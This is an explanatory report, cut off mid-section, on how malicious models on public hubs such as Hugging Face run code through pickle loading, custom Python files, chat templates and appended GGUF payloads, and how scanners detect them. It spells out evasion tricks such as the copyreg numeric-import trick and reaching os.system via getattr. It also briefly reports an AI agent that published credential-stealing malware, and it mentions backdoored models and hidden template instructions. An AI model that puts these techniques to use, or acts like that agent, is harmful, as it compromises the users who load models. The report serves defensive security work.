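# Automated detection of malicious models on public model hubs

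## How a downloaded model can run code, and how hubs scan uploads

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download trained machine-learning models. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, anyone with an account can add a repository, which is one model's page with all its files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, put new uploads at thousands a day and consider manual review impractical at that rate.

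Nearly all of these models are harmless, but a few carry malware, such as a program that steals passwords or gives a stranger control of the computer. People cannot open every upload, so software has to do a first sorting, called triage, to decide which models look harmless and which ones a person should examine first. Understanding what the software can base this decision on requires knowing what a repository contains and at which points a model can do damage.

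### Four places from which harm can come

Most of a repository is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which often take up many gigabytes. The repository also contains settings files, documentation and sometimes Python code. Most users never open these files. They write a line or two of Python that calls a library such as Transformers, Hugging Face's tool for loading models, and the library downloads the files and builds the model in memory.

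The weights file itself can be dangerous if it is in pickle format, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file carries out instructions in the file.

A model can also run code through custom Python files that its developer includes in the repository. A settings file can fully describe a model built from standard parts, but a model with a new kind of layer needs code to define how its weights fit together. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then automatically imports certain files, including those whose names begin with `modeling_`, and these files run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Including custom code is legitimate, and well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1 depend on it. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

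Python code can also do harm without this option if a visitor follows instructions on the model's page to run a script by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case from May 2026. The repository imitated a real OpenAI release, copied its documentation almost word for word and included a script, `loader.py`, that downloaded a password-stealing program onto Windows machines. The hub's counter showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository.

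Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and turns the list of messages in a conversation into the single continuous text that the model reads. The template usually cannot reach the operating system. Düzgün points out that common runtimes (the programs that run a model on a user's own machine) process templates in a restricted engine that is not built on Python. But a template can add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees and the model follows.

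The last place an attack can hide is in the numerical weights, whatever the file format. Someone can train a backdoor into a model so that it behaves harmfully only when the input contains a particular trigger. Loading such a model runs no hostile code, so a scanner that searches for code won't detect the backdoor. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoored models among the dangers of reusing other people's models, but its scanner examines only what happens while a pickle file loads. Most of the scanners that hubs use have a similar focus because of the way pickle works.

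### What happens when a pickle file loads

A pickle file is a list of short instructions for a simple machine inside Python. The instructions add values to a stack or remove them from it. In the simplest example in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the file stores a single sentence of text. Its instructions give the format version and the length of the data, put the sentence on the stack, save it for possible reuse, and stop. Python then returns the top value on the stack, without having run any code other than pickle's own.

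Objects with structure need more than this. The same page saves an object that belongs to a class with the name `Data` (a class is a template for making objects) and has one attribute, `important_stuff`, with the value "42". Leaving out the bookkeeping, loading the file goes as follows:

1. Two instructions put the texts `__main__` and `Data` on the stack.
2. The instruction `STACK_GLOBAL` takes both texts off, treats them as the name of a Python module and of something inside it, imports that thing, and puts it on the stack. The stack now holds the class itself.
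3. The next instruction adds an empty set of arguments, and `NEWOBJ` uses the class and the arguments to create a new object.
4. An empty dictionary goes on the stack, then the texts `important_stuff` and `42`, and `SETITEM` enters the two texts in the dictionary as a pair.
5. `BUILD` copies the contents of the dictionary into the object as its attributes.
6. `STOP` ends the program, and Python returns the finished object.

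The file contains only the name `Data`, not its code, and the user's own Python installation supplies whatever has that name. The format doesn't restrict names to harmless things. A closely related instruction, `REDUCE`, calls a function with arguments that the file also provides. If that function passes commands to the operating system, the command runs during loading, before the user has asked the model anything. Hugging Face notes that a pickle file can refer to existing functions but cannot include new ones. This limitation protects very little, because Python's built-in functions `exec` and `eval` can run text as code.

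Scanning is difficult because harmless models also routinely import and call functions, so neither action is evidence of malice in itself. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a library whose saved models call a function that reads the weights back from disk; the models could not be loaded without that call. Qin and colleagues divide the instructions that deserve attention into those that import something, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. Alteration is usually harmless, such as adding an item to a list, but the same instruction can also change parts of Python outside the model.

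The pickle is often wrapped in another file format. PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, can store the pickle's instructions with other data in a ZIP or similar archive, and its loader first has to locate them. A scanner must find the same instructions in the same place as the loader does, or it may read the wrong part of the file or stop scanning.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default rejected any pickle file that uses imports outside a short approved list, which helps protect users from malicious files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered their models only as pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model this loader could not open. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep their users' models working, which leaves those users to rely on scanners or their own judgment of the publisher.

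### Safetensors and GGUF

The more thorough remedy is a file format that contains no instructions. Hugging Face released one, Safetensors, in September 2022. A Safetensors file contains numbers and a description of how they are arranged, and loading it just copies the numbers into memory. Hugging Face had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the format. GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers, followed in August 2023. It also restricts the file to data in a fixed layout: a header, a table of settings, a table listing the blocks of weights (tensors), and then the weights.

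With either format, the file no longer determines which functions run when it is loaded, which removes the easiest route for ordinary malware. The rest of the repository is unchanged. A Safetensors model can still come with custom Python code, and its chat template sits in a separate text file next to the weights. Neither format prevents backdoors, because a backdoor consists of valid numbers. Kellas and colleagues observed that owners who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle version in the repository for older software. Users may still load that version.

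GGUF is somewhat more exposed to attack than Safetensors because one file holds more kinds of content. Its settings include the chat template and, according to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, can also include system instructions. Düzgün describes a second weakness. The header and the tensor table determine where the weights end, and runtimes ignore any bytes that follow, so an attacker can append a complete program to a GGUF file without changing how the model behaves. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. The Safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting any file whose tensors do not exactly fill the data section.

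### How much pickle is left

Pickle has become much less common among new models, though the published figures need careful interpretation. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. File extensions suggested that 10,125 files might contain pickle. For 8,859 of them, the hub displayed a valid pickle scan result, which the team accepted as confirmation. They tested the other 1,266 individually, for instance by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and found that 685 needed pickle and 580 did not; one file was inaccessible. In total, they found 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the repositories sampled. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

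Kellas and colleagues had arrived at 44.9% for March 2025. The age of the models sampled is probably the main reason for the gap, so the two figures are not evidence that pickle use fell by four fifths in a little over a year. Kellas and colleagues sampled 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, including models from the years when pickle was the normal choice and Safetensors did not exist. Qin and colleagues excluded all of those older models. The two teams also identified pickle differently, since Kellas and colleagues used only file extensions, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected on the same kind of evidence, just 580 turned out not to need pickle.

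The 9.3% figure is more relevant for sorting new uploads. However, both studies sampled only popular repositories, and new uploads have no downloads yet, so neither study measures how common pickle is among obscure uploads. Older models still matter to users, because in March 2025 people were downloading repositories that contained only pickle models more than 400 million times a month.

### What Hugging Face does with a new file

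Hugging Face scans files whenever an owner adds or changes something. In July 2026, the menu of its security documentation listed malware, pickle and secrets scans, and two outside scanners, Protect AI and JFrog. The secrets scan looks for passwords and access keys that owners have published by mistake, not malicious models. VirusTotal joined as another source of information on malware in October 2025.

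Hugging Face's own pickle scan reads the instructions in a file without running them and extracts the imports. It compares these with lists of safe and unsafe names, shows the imports next to the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face describes the lists as best-effort and the scan as "not 100% foolproof".

ClamAV is a free antivirus program that checks every file for traces of known malware. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that a scan follows each commit, or saved change, and can take a few minutes. The pickle documentation still says that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. That may be out of date, because Cisco has since begun scanning every public file on the hub with an updated ClamAV engine and detection rules made for the purpose.

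Protect AI, a security company, runs its scanner Guardian on the files of all public repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company, Guardian detects attacks through pickle and through Keras, a framework whose files can also contain code, and it draws on reports from outside researchers who earn rewards for finding new methods. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian had covered 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025, and had reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is far too many models for people to review in the order they were flagged.

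The security firm JFrog, a Hugging Face partner since March 2025 (JFrog, 2025), tries to shorten such lists. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds for signs of harmful use. JFrog's product documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, describes a scan that first identifies models that execute code on loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. The file types include GGUF and the various pickle formats. JFrog also warns that its verdicts can differ from those of Hugging Face, which may put a danger label on a harmless model or leave a malicious one without a label.

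VirusTotal is a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products. According to Hugging Face's October 2025 announcement, the hub computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each file and checks whether VirusTotal has analysed a file with the same hash, without sending it the file's contents. The result appears beside those of the other scanners, with a link to the public report (VirusTotal, 2025). This check takes few resources and works well for malware already in circulation, but changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so a newly made file will normally have no record. The practice may have widened since. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis of two public repositories that an intruder had used for storage, mentions that Hugging Face uploaded all the files in them to VirusTotal for scanning. It is unclear whether Hugging Face now does this for every new file.

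Users see the scan results as small labels in the file list. A Hugging Face employee keeps a test repository, *42-eicar-street*, that shows these labels on harmless dummy files. Clean files are labelled "Safe". A file that imports `eval` is labelled "Unsafe", with a note naming the import, while an acceptable pickle has the remark "No problematic imports detected". A banner at the top of the page gives the number of unsafe files. In the pickle results that Qin and colleagues collected in 2026, 5,840 files were graded "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected the 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. A file with no label has not passed the scan. It may not have been scanned yet, or the scan may have failed. The labels are warnings, and the owner of an unsafe file is advised to remove it.

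These tools provide much less coverage of the custom Python code that some models run when loaded. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV and three model scanners over the repositories they studied and got no findings in this code. The code may have been clean, but the team's explanation is that such tools mainly examine saved model files and were never meant for the surrounding code. The same study found no documented automatic scanning at ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub as of October 2025. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution themselves, which is feasible with 16 repositories.

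### Measuring a scanner's errors

Several scanners give different verdicts on the same file, so it matters how we measure their mistakes. Four figures are common, and a made-up example shows how they relate. Suppose a scanner receives 1,020 files, of which 21 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Passed | Scan not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 18 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Harmless files | 49 | 931 | 19 | 999 |
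| All files | 67 | 933 | 20 | 1,020 |

Scanning coverage is the share of files that the scanner finishes analyzing, here 1,000 of 1,020, or 98%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags, here 49 of the 980 it managed to scan, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it passes as harmless, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here only 18 of 67, or 27%. Someone reviewing these alerts would find that 73 in 100 are false, though a product description that says "5% false positives" could easily lead them to expect only 5 in 100.

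Coverage is the figure most often missing from such descriptions, and without it the false-negative rate can mislead. Qin and colleagues calculate both error rates only over files that a scanner finished, as the example does, so the malicious file whose scan failed does not count as a miss. In their tests, seven attack files were packaged in a way that kept all three existing scanners from completing an analysis. These files lowered the scanners' coverage but did not change their false-negative rates, even though loading any of them would have run the attacker's code.

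## What counts as malicious, suspicious or merely unsafe

Calculating a scanner's error rates requires first deciding which files are malicious. Researchers who study model hubs decide this in different ways, partly because they use the same few words for three different properties of a file.

A file is unsafe if its format lets it run code when someone loads it. Every pickle file is unsafe in this sense, including those that OpenAI and NVIDIA publish. Python files that run under `trust_remote_code` are also unsafe, but Safetensors files are not.

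A file is suspicious if it contains something that attacks also use, such as an import of `eval`, an operating system command, or the address of an outside server.

A file is malicious if someone built it to harm the people who load or use it, for instance by stealing their passwords, deleting their data or giving a stranger control of their computer.

Most malicious files are also unsafe and suspicious, but not all are. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises the five malicious models that Düzgün found in a scan of the whole hub. Two of them were GGUF files with a Windows remote-control program appended. Loading them runs no code, so they were malicious without being unsafe.

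Hugging Face's labels differ from these definitions. Its "unsafe" label usually indicates a listed import, which by itself makes a file only suspicious as defined here. In its malware documentation, Hugging Face uses "infected", "unsafe" and "suspicious" for the same flagged file.

### What a scanner can observe

A scanner can tell from a file's format that it is unsafe, and from its contents that it is suspicious. Whether the file is malicious depends on what its author meant it to do. Files don't record intent, so the scanner, or the person reading its report, has to infer it from what the code would do and the circumstances of the upload.

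A model file can have suspicious contents without being malicious. One example is a call to Python's built-in function `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by name. JFrog notes that a file can use it to fetch the `forward` function of an image-recognition model, which is a normal step in rebuilding that model, or the `system` function of Python's `os` module, which runs operating-system commands. A scanner that looks only for `getattr` gives the same alert for both.

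Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, counted such functions while running their scanner, MalHug, over 705,991 Hugging Face models. They found `getattr` 3,775 times in pickle files, checked what the files passed to it, and identified no malicious use. The other functions in their published count, including `exec`, `eval` and `os.system`, appeared only 78 times in pickle files, and the team classed 76 pickle models as malicious. One model can contain several of these calls, so the 78 calls may not correspond one to one with the 76 models. Although either `exec` or `getattr` makes a file suspicious, the counts suggest that `exec` is strong evidence that a model is malicious and `getattr` is almost none.

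Hugging Face's rules also depend on intent. According to the copy of its content policy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms, the hub restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A scanner can supply evidence, but a person has to judge whether a model was designed for that purpose.

### Hard cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to six kinds of upload. The two models in the last rows are assumed to use Safetensors and have no custom code.

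| Upload | Unsafe | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file that only prints a message | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Research" model that gives an outside server control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pickle file named as benign, flagged for `getattr` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Password-stealing code without any weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model stripped of its safety training | No | No | No |
| Model with a harmful backdoor | No | No | Yes |

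A proof-of-concept upload is a model that a researcher builds to show that an attack works, and it typically just prints a message. Hugging Face's pickle documentation gives the example of a file that uses `exec` to print a taunt and then returns the data its recipient expected. The code runs without the recipient's agreement, but it doesn't take or damage anything.

Other demonstrations open the calculator or a web page, and some contact a server that the researcher controls. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* classes such contact as benign. Contacting a server is closer to malicious behavior than printing a message, because it gives the researcher at least the network address of whoever loaded the file.

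The same post also describes malicious uploads. A user named baller423 published a PyTorch model, goober2, that opened a reverse shell, which connected the computer loading the model to an outside machine and accepted commands from that machine. After the model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same code with different server addresses in models from an account called star23.

Researchers may have made the goober2 and star23 models. The address in goober2 belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page for one star23 model carried a warning not to download it. JFrog also connected a decoy computer with fake secrets to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day.

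Other evidence suggested that the star23 models were malicious. Users reported another of them as dangerous, apparently after loading it, and Hugging Face blocked it. Zhao and colleagues counted ten star23 models, which were labeled "for research use" but successfully connected to servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.

The star23 models are best classed as malicious whatever the uploader's motive, though this may be unfair to the uploader. Someone who loads a model through a library may never see the warning on its page, and the code gives whoever runs the server control of that person's computer. Giving a stranger this control is a harm even if the stranger never uses it. JFrog points out that security researchers are not supposed to publish working exploits. A demonstration could have made the same point by connecting to the user's own machine.

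A reassuring name does not show that a file is safe, since an attacker could choose the same name, just as a warning on the page does not excuse a file. An unknown user uploaded a test model called `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl` ("FP" stands for false positive), and the hub's scanners marked it "unsafe". JFrog traced the alert to a `getattr` call that fetched the `forward` function of an image-recognition model. That call does no harm, so the file is harmless.

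A repository may also contain no model at all. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that JFrog discovered on 24 November 2026. An AI agent published a fake Llama model whose Python files stole passwords and keys. The model's settings file directed the loading library to the attacker's code, which would run before the library read any weights. Five hours after publishing it, the same account returned under a new name with a repository that had no weights, and the hub showed no warning for this one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

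*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a popular imitation that likewise contained no neural network and benefited only the attacker. In both cases the harm lay in the code, so the definitions have to cover everything in a repository, not only its model files. Missing weights alone are weak evidence of malice, since 133,058 (19%) of the repositories Zhao and colleagues examined held only a documentation page and a small settings file. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a repository that has no weights but includes code that runs on loading.

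### Uncensored models and backdoors

Developers train most language models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people remove this training and publish the modified models as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with these tags in July 2026. Such models can help someone attack other people. Anthropic found that one popular open model, GLM-5.3, produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

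However, an abliterated model, which has had its refusals removed, does not attack the person who loads it. Whether the hub should host it is a policy question, which Hugging Face has not answered consistently. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader and a version from a different account described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, argues that the process only makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves but objects to distributing the resulting models to everyone.

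A malware scanner should therefore not flag a model just for being uncensored, and a hub that wants to restrict uncensored models needs a separate check. However, an attacker can use the label as bait. According to ThreatRoundup, all five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as uncensored. But 6,500 models were tagged uncensored in July, more than a thousand for each malicious one, so the label is weak evidence that any particular file is malicious.

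A search for hostile code finds nothing in a backdoored model, even though someone trained it to harm its users. The definition of malice therefore has to include harm to people who use a model as well as to those who load it. Intent matters here too, because a model that gives a wrong answer to certain inputs is malicious if someone trained it to do so on purpose, but defective if the cause was careless training.

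### Wrong and disputed labels

Testing a scanner requires files with reliable labels, and few good collections exist. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found no high-quality collection of malicious uploads, so they ran their scanner on the hub itself and had experienced researchers review what it flagged. The reviewers found that some of the code flagged as malicious came from researchers' experiments and posed no direct harm. The team still counted "proof-of-concept" as a class of malicious upload, alongside remote control and information theft, so its total of 91 malicious models is not a count of attacks.

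Labels taken from a hub can be worse. Qin and colleagues found 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them image-recognition models that used `getattr` legitimately. Each of the three existing scanners in their comparison flagged all 21. If the team had accepted the hub's labels, these false positives would have counted as correct detections.

Labels from earlier research also need checking. When Qin and colleagues reused the malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, they removed one, `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, because it showed harmless behaviour both when they inspected it by hand and when they loaded it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a file does. Their final test set has 92 malicious files. If they had kept the mislabelled file, a scanner that made no mistakes would have appeared to miss 1 of 93 attacks, or 1.1%.

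Model owners sometimes challenge a label. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model that grades the severity of software vulnerabilities were "pretty sure" that its "unsafe" warning was wrong and asked where to report it. The person who replied knew little about the procedure and pointed them to the pickle documentation, where readers are invited to send an email.

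### Should a scanner flag demonstrations?

JFrog has treated some demonstrations as harmless and others as malicious. In its post about goober2, it called a file that opens the Mac calculator an "unharmful" demonstration. In March 2025, it wrote that a model called `MustEr/vgg16_light`, which opens the Windows calculator, had "clear malicious intent", and it counted the hub's milder "suspicious" label as a miss. Yet in the earlier post, JFrog wrote that its own research team had uploaded another model from the MustEr account, so `vgg16_light` was probably meant to demonstrate an attack.

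JFrog still has a good reason to want an alert, because an attacker could replace the calculator command with one that downloads malware, and a scanner that misses the first file may well miss the second. Demonstrations also reveal new ways around scanners. The other MustEr model, for example, used a Python module, `runpy`, that Hugging Face's scan did not catch at the time. An exemption for demonstrations would be easy to abuse, since attackers could present their uploads as research. People looking for a working model also lose little if a scanner warns them about a file that opens a calculator.

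The argument against labelling demonstrations as malware is that they outnumber real attacks. JFrog observed that most "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. If a scanner flags all of them as malware, reviewers will spend much of the day on files that harm nobody, and anyone who counts them as attacks will overstate the danger. Treating their authors as attackers could also discourage useful work. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, bans using its platform to deliver malicious programs but explicitly allows material for research into malware and exploits.

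The choice greatly affects measured accuracy. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, asks a language model to judge a pickle file from a summary of what the file would do. Its instructions define any action beyond loading the model's structure and weights as malicious, even printing a message. With the default language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scanner caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones. With GPT-4.1-nano, it wrongly flagged three but missed 24, which the team describes as obvious proofs of concept that did no real damage. The table shows the results if these 24 files are counted as harmless and every verdict stays the same.

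| | Demonstrations count as malicious | Demonstrations count as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: malicious files missed | 0 of 92 (0%) | 0 of 68 (0%) |
| DeepSeek: harmless files flagged | 7 of 959 (0.7%) | 31 of 983 (3.2%) |
| DeepSeek: precision | 92 of 99 (93%) | 68 of 99 (69%) |
| GPT: malicious files missed | 24 of 92 (26%) | 0 of 68 (0%) |
| GPT: harmless files flagged | 3 of 959 (0.3%) | 3 of 983 (0.3%) |
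| GPT: precision | 68 of 71 (96%) | 68 of 71 (96%) |

The GPT version is clearly worse than the default version under the team's definition, because it misses a quarter of all attacks. Under the other definition, it misses none and raises about a tenth as many false alerts as the default. Even the remaining 68 files may include demonstrations, because the test set contains two attacks the team wrote and seven examples from other researchers.

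A test set could avoid forcing this choice by recording both the attack technique each file uses and what its code does to the person who loads it. Developers could then check whether their scanner recognises a technique even in a harmless example, and a hub could see how many of its alerts concern files that would hurt someone. When a hub sorts uploads, a harmless demonstration fits best in the suspicious category, because it deserves an alert but is less urgent to review than a reverse shell.

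## Scanners that match names against lists

The oldest way to check a pickle file, and the one that takes the least work, is to compare the names of its imports with a list. The scanner needs no information about the model's purpose or what the file does with its imports. PickleScan is a free scanner of this kind. In an example on its download page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, it reports one infected file and one dangerous import, `eval`, in a Hugging Face repository named `totally-harmless-model`.

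Qin and colleagues timed three of these scanners on a laptop and measured averages of 0.16 to 0.25 seconds per model, which is fast enough for a hub to scan every upload. The kind of mistake a scanner makes depends mostly on its list.

### Forbidden names, permitted names, or both

ModelScan, a free program from Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden names. It raises an alert if a file imports something on the list and passes everything else. Its typical error is therefore to miss an attack that uses an unlisted function. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. To demonstrate this, the company uploaded a test file with a dangerous import to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag it. The import lets an attacker replace the model with another from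 the internet.

Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious models, and it missed nine. Five called functions that were not on ModelScan's list. Three used functions such as `numpy.load` to bring in more code during loading, which a scan of the original file could not find. The last had more than one `STOP` instruction, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. Python stops there too, so this file could do harm only if another malicious file loaded it in an unusual way.

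Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, has a list of permitted names and raises an alert about everything else. This catches attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless models that use any library the list leaves out. The default list permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`. Almost every real model imports at least the function that rebuilds its weights from PyTorch or another library, so almost every model sets off an alert.

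PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both a permitted list and a forbidden list. Its maintainers add a name to the forbidden list when someone reports an attack that the scanner missed. Many names are on neither list, and the scanner's errors depend on how people treat warnings about them. If these warnings count as alerts, PickleScan raises false alarms as Fickling does, though fewer because its permitted list is longer. If only forbidden names count, it misses attacks as ModelScan does. Hugging Face's "caution" label probably covers most of the unknown names. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, about a third of the pickle files with a scan result had this label.

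The three scanners responded differently to two attack files that the same team wrote. A table in Python's `copyreg` module lets a pickle file import something by number instead of by name. The table is normally empty, but the attack files add an entry that links a number to `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and then import that number. A scanner that lists the imports finds `copyreg` but not `os.system`. ModelScan read both files and passed them. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it did not recognize `copyreg`; it did not detect that the files would call `os.system`. Fickling could not finish either scan because of a bug.

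### A test on 1,051 models

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published a comparison of the three scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. The first of the two sources of models was the team's own survey of popular Hugging Face repositories, which supplied 685 pickle files without a valid scan result and the 21 files the hub had labelled "unsafe". The team inspected these 706 files by hand and found nothing malicious. It then added nine attacks: the two that use `copyreg`, and seven packaged in unusual ways according to other researchers' instructions.

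The second source was Kellas and colleagues' collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious ones on Hugging Face. One of the 84 was the mislabelled sentiment model, which Qin and colleagues apparently moved to the harmless group, judging by the totals.

The table gives the published percentages, and the numbers of flagged and passed files are calculated from them. The last two columns cover only the files that a scanner finished scanning.

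| Scanner | List | Scans completed | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden names | 833 of 1,051 (79.3%) | 37 of 750 (4.9%) | 7 of 83 (8.4%) |
| PickleScan | Both | 1,033 of 1,051 (98.3%) | 272 of 949 (28.7%) | 0 of 84 (0%) |
| Fickling | Permitted names | 1,039 of 1,051 (98.9%) | 951 of 956 (99.5%) | 1 of 83 (1.2%) |

The results are largely as expected from the lists. ModelScan raised the fewest false alerts and missed the most attacks. Fickling caught all but one attack, but it also flagged nearly every harmless model, so its alerts carry almost no information. The miss is surprising for a scanner that permits so few names, and may be due to a bug.

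PickleScan's 0% excludes unfinished scans. It failed to flag eight of the 92 malicious models because it could not finish scanning them. With unfinished scans included, Fickling failed to flag 10 and ModelScan 16 (17%). Whether these files reach users as if they were safe depends on how the hub handles failed scans.

ModelScan's false-positive rate in this test may overstate its rate on ordinary uploads. Of its 37 false alerts, 21 were for the files the hub had labelled "unsafe". The other 16 came from the older collection, where Kellas and colleagues had also counted 16. ModelScan raised no false alerts on the roughly 476 files it could read among those without a hub result. The test heavily overrepresents "unsafe" files because the team included all 21 it found among 8,859 scanned files. But the team included none of the 2,998 "caution" files from the survey, so the rate for a typical batch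 of popular models remains uncertain.

Qin and colleagues tested Protect AI's free ModelScan, so the figures also don't apply to Guardian, the company's other scanner, which produces its results on Hugging Face. Protect AI now belongs to the security company Palo Alto Networks, according to Protect AI's *ModelScan* page.

The 21 harmless files labelled "unsafe" are more worrying for anyone who relies on the hub's labels, since that is the most serious of its three grades. The most popular of them, published by boltzgen, had about 600,000 downloads a month. The label may be right more often among obscure uploads, where malware is probably more common.

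### Can a longer list of permitted names help?

The 99.5% false-positive rate comes from Fickling's default list, not from permitted lists in general. In September 2025, Trail of Bits released a separate list for machine learning. The company collected the imports from 3,000 pickle files in the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and kept the harmless ones. A function or class qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

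- It cannot run code or cause code to run.
- It cannot read or change parts of an object.
- It cannot fetch other Python objects.
- It cannot start loading another pickle.

In the company's own test, Fickling with this list passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one. The list can be short because most popular models use the same few imports.

The test was fairly easy, though. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files Trail of Bits used to write the list. The company made the malicious files by inserting attack code into clean ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about models from uncommon libraries or attacks in unusual packaging. Even so, the default list and the new one differ so much that a false-positive rate for Fickling is hard to interpret without knowing which list it used.

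The four conditions also explain why a list should name individual functions rather than whole libraries. Hugging Face's pickle documentation suggests a file of permitted imports in which the line `numpy.*` could allow everything in NumPy, a common numerical library. That would include `numpy.load`, one of the functions that got attacks past ModelScan.

### Why `getattr` causes so many false alerts

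Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and they triggered alerts because they import `getattr`. In the 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues, `getattr` accounted for 4,231 of the 4,639 uses of risky functions and features (91.2%) in models and dataset-loading scripts. The survey found no malicious use of `getattr`.

A YOLO model needs `getattr` because of a component called `Detect`, which produces the model's final output, the boxes around the objects it recognises in a picture. `Detect` calculates this output in a method (a function that belongs to an object) called `forward`. When Python saves a reference to a method like this, it writes instructions in the pickle file to look the method up with `getattr` when the file loads, rather than copying the method's code.

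An attacker can use the same steps to reach a dangerous function. JFrog's *Pickle-based model using getattr maliciously* gives an example of ordinary Python code that fetches `os.system` and uses it to delete the user's files. The table compares the YOLO model with a pickle file that does the same thing as JFrog's example.

| | YOLO model | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Function imported | `getattr` | `getattr` |
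| Object it receives | The `Detect` component | Python's `os` module |
| Text it receives | `forward` | `system` |
| What it returns | The method that finds objects in a picture | The function that runs operating-system commands |
| What happens next | The model keeps the method for later use | The file calls the function with a command that deletes files |

Only the first row contains the import that triggers the alert, and it is the same in both cases. The words `forward` and `system` are ordinary text in the file, so a scanner that checks only imports does not check them. The `os` module might also appear among the imports in this example, but an attacker can often avoid that by using another `getattr` call to fetch `os` from one of the many Python libraries that import it.

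A list of names cannot separate harmless uses of `getattr` from malicious ones, because it has to treat the name the same way every time. Forbidding `getattr` makes the scanner flag harmless YOLO models, while permitting it lets an attacker reach forbidden functions without importing them by name.

Other names cause the same problem. All three scanners flagged a model from the European weather centre ECMWF because it imports `functools.partial`, which prepares a function by filling in some of its arguments in advance. The model uses it to set up ordinary layers. They also flagged a model that uses `getattr` only to look up training settings, such as how often to save progress.

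Settling such cases requires checking what the function receives and what the file does with the result. JFrog does this for `getattr`, as does DITTO, the scanner Qin and colleagues developed.

### Lists that block imports during loading

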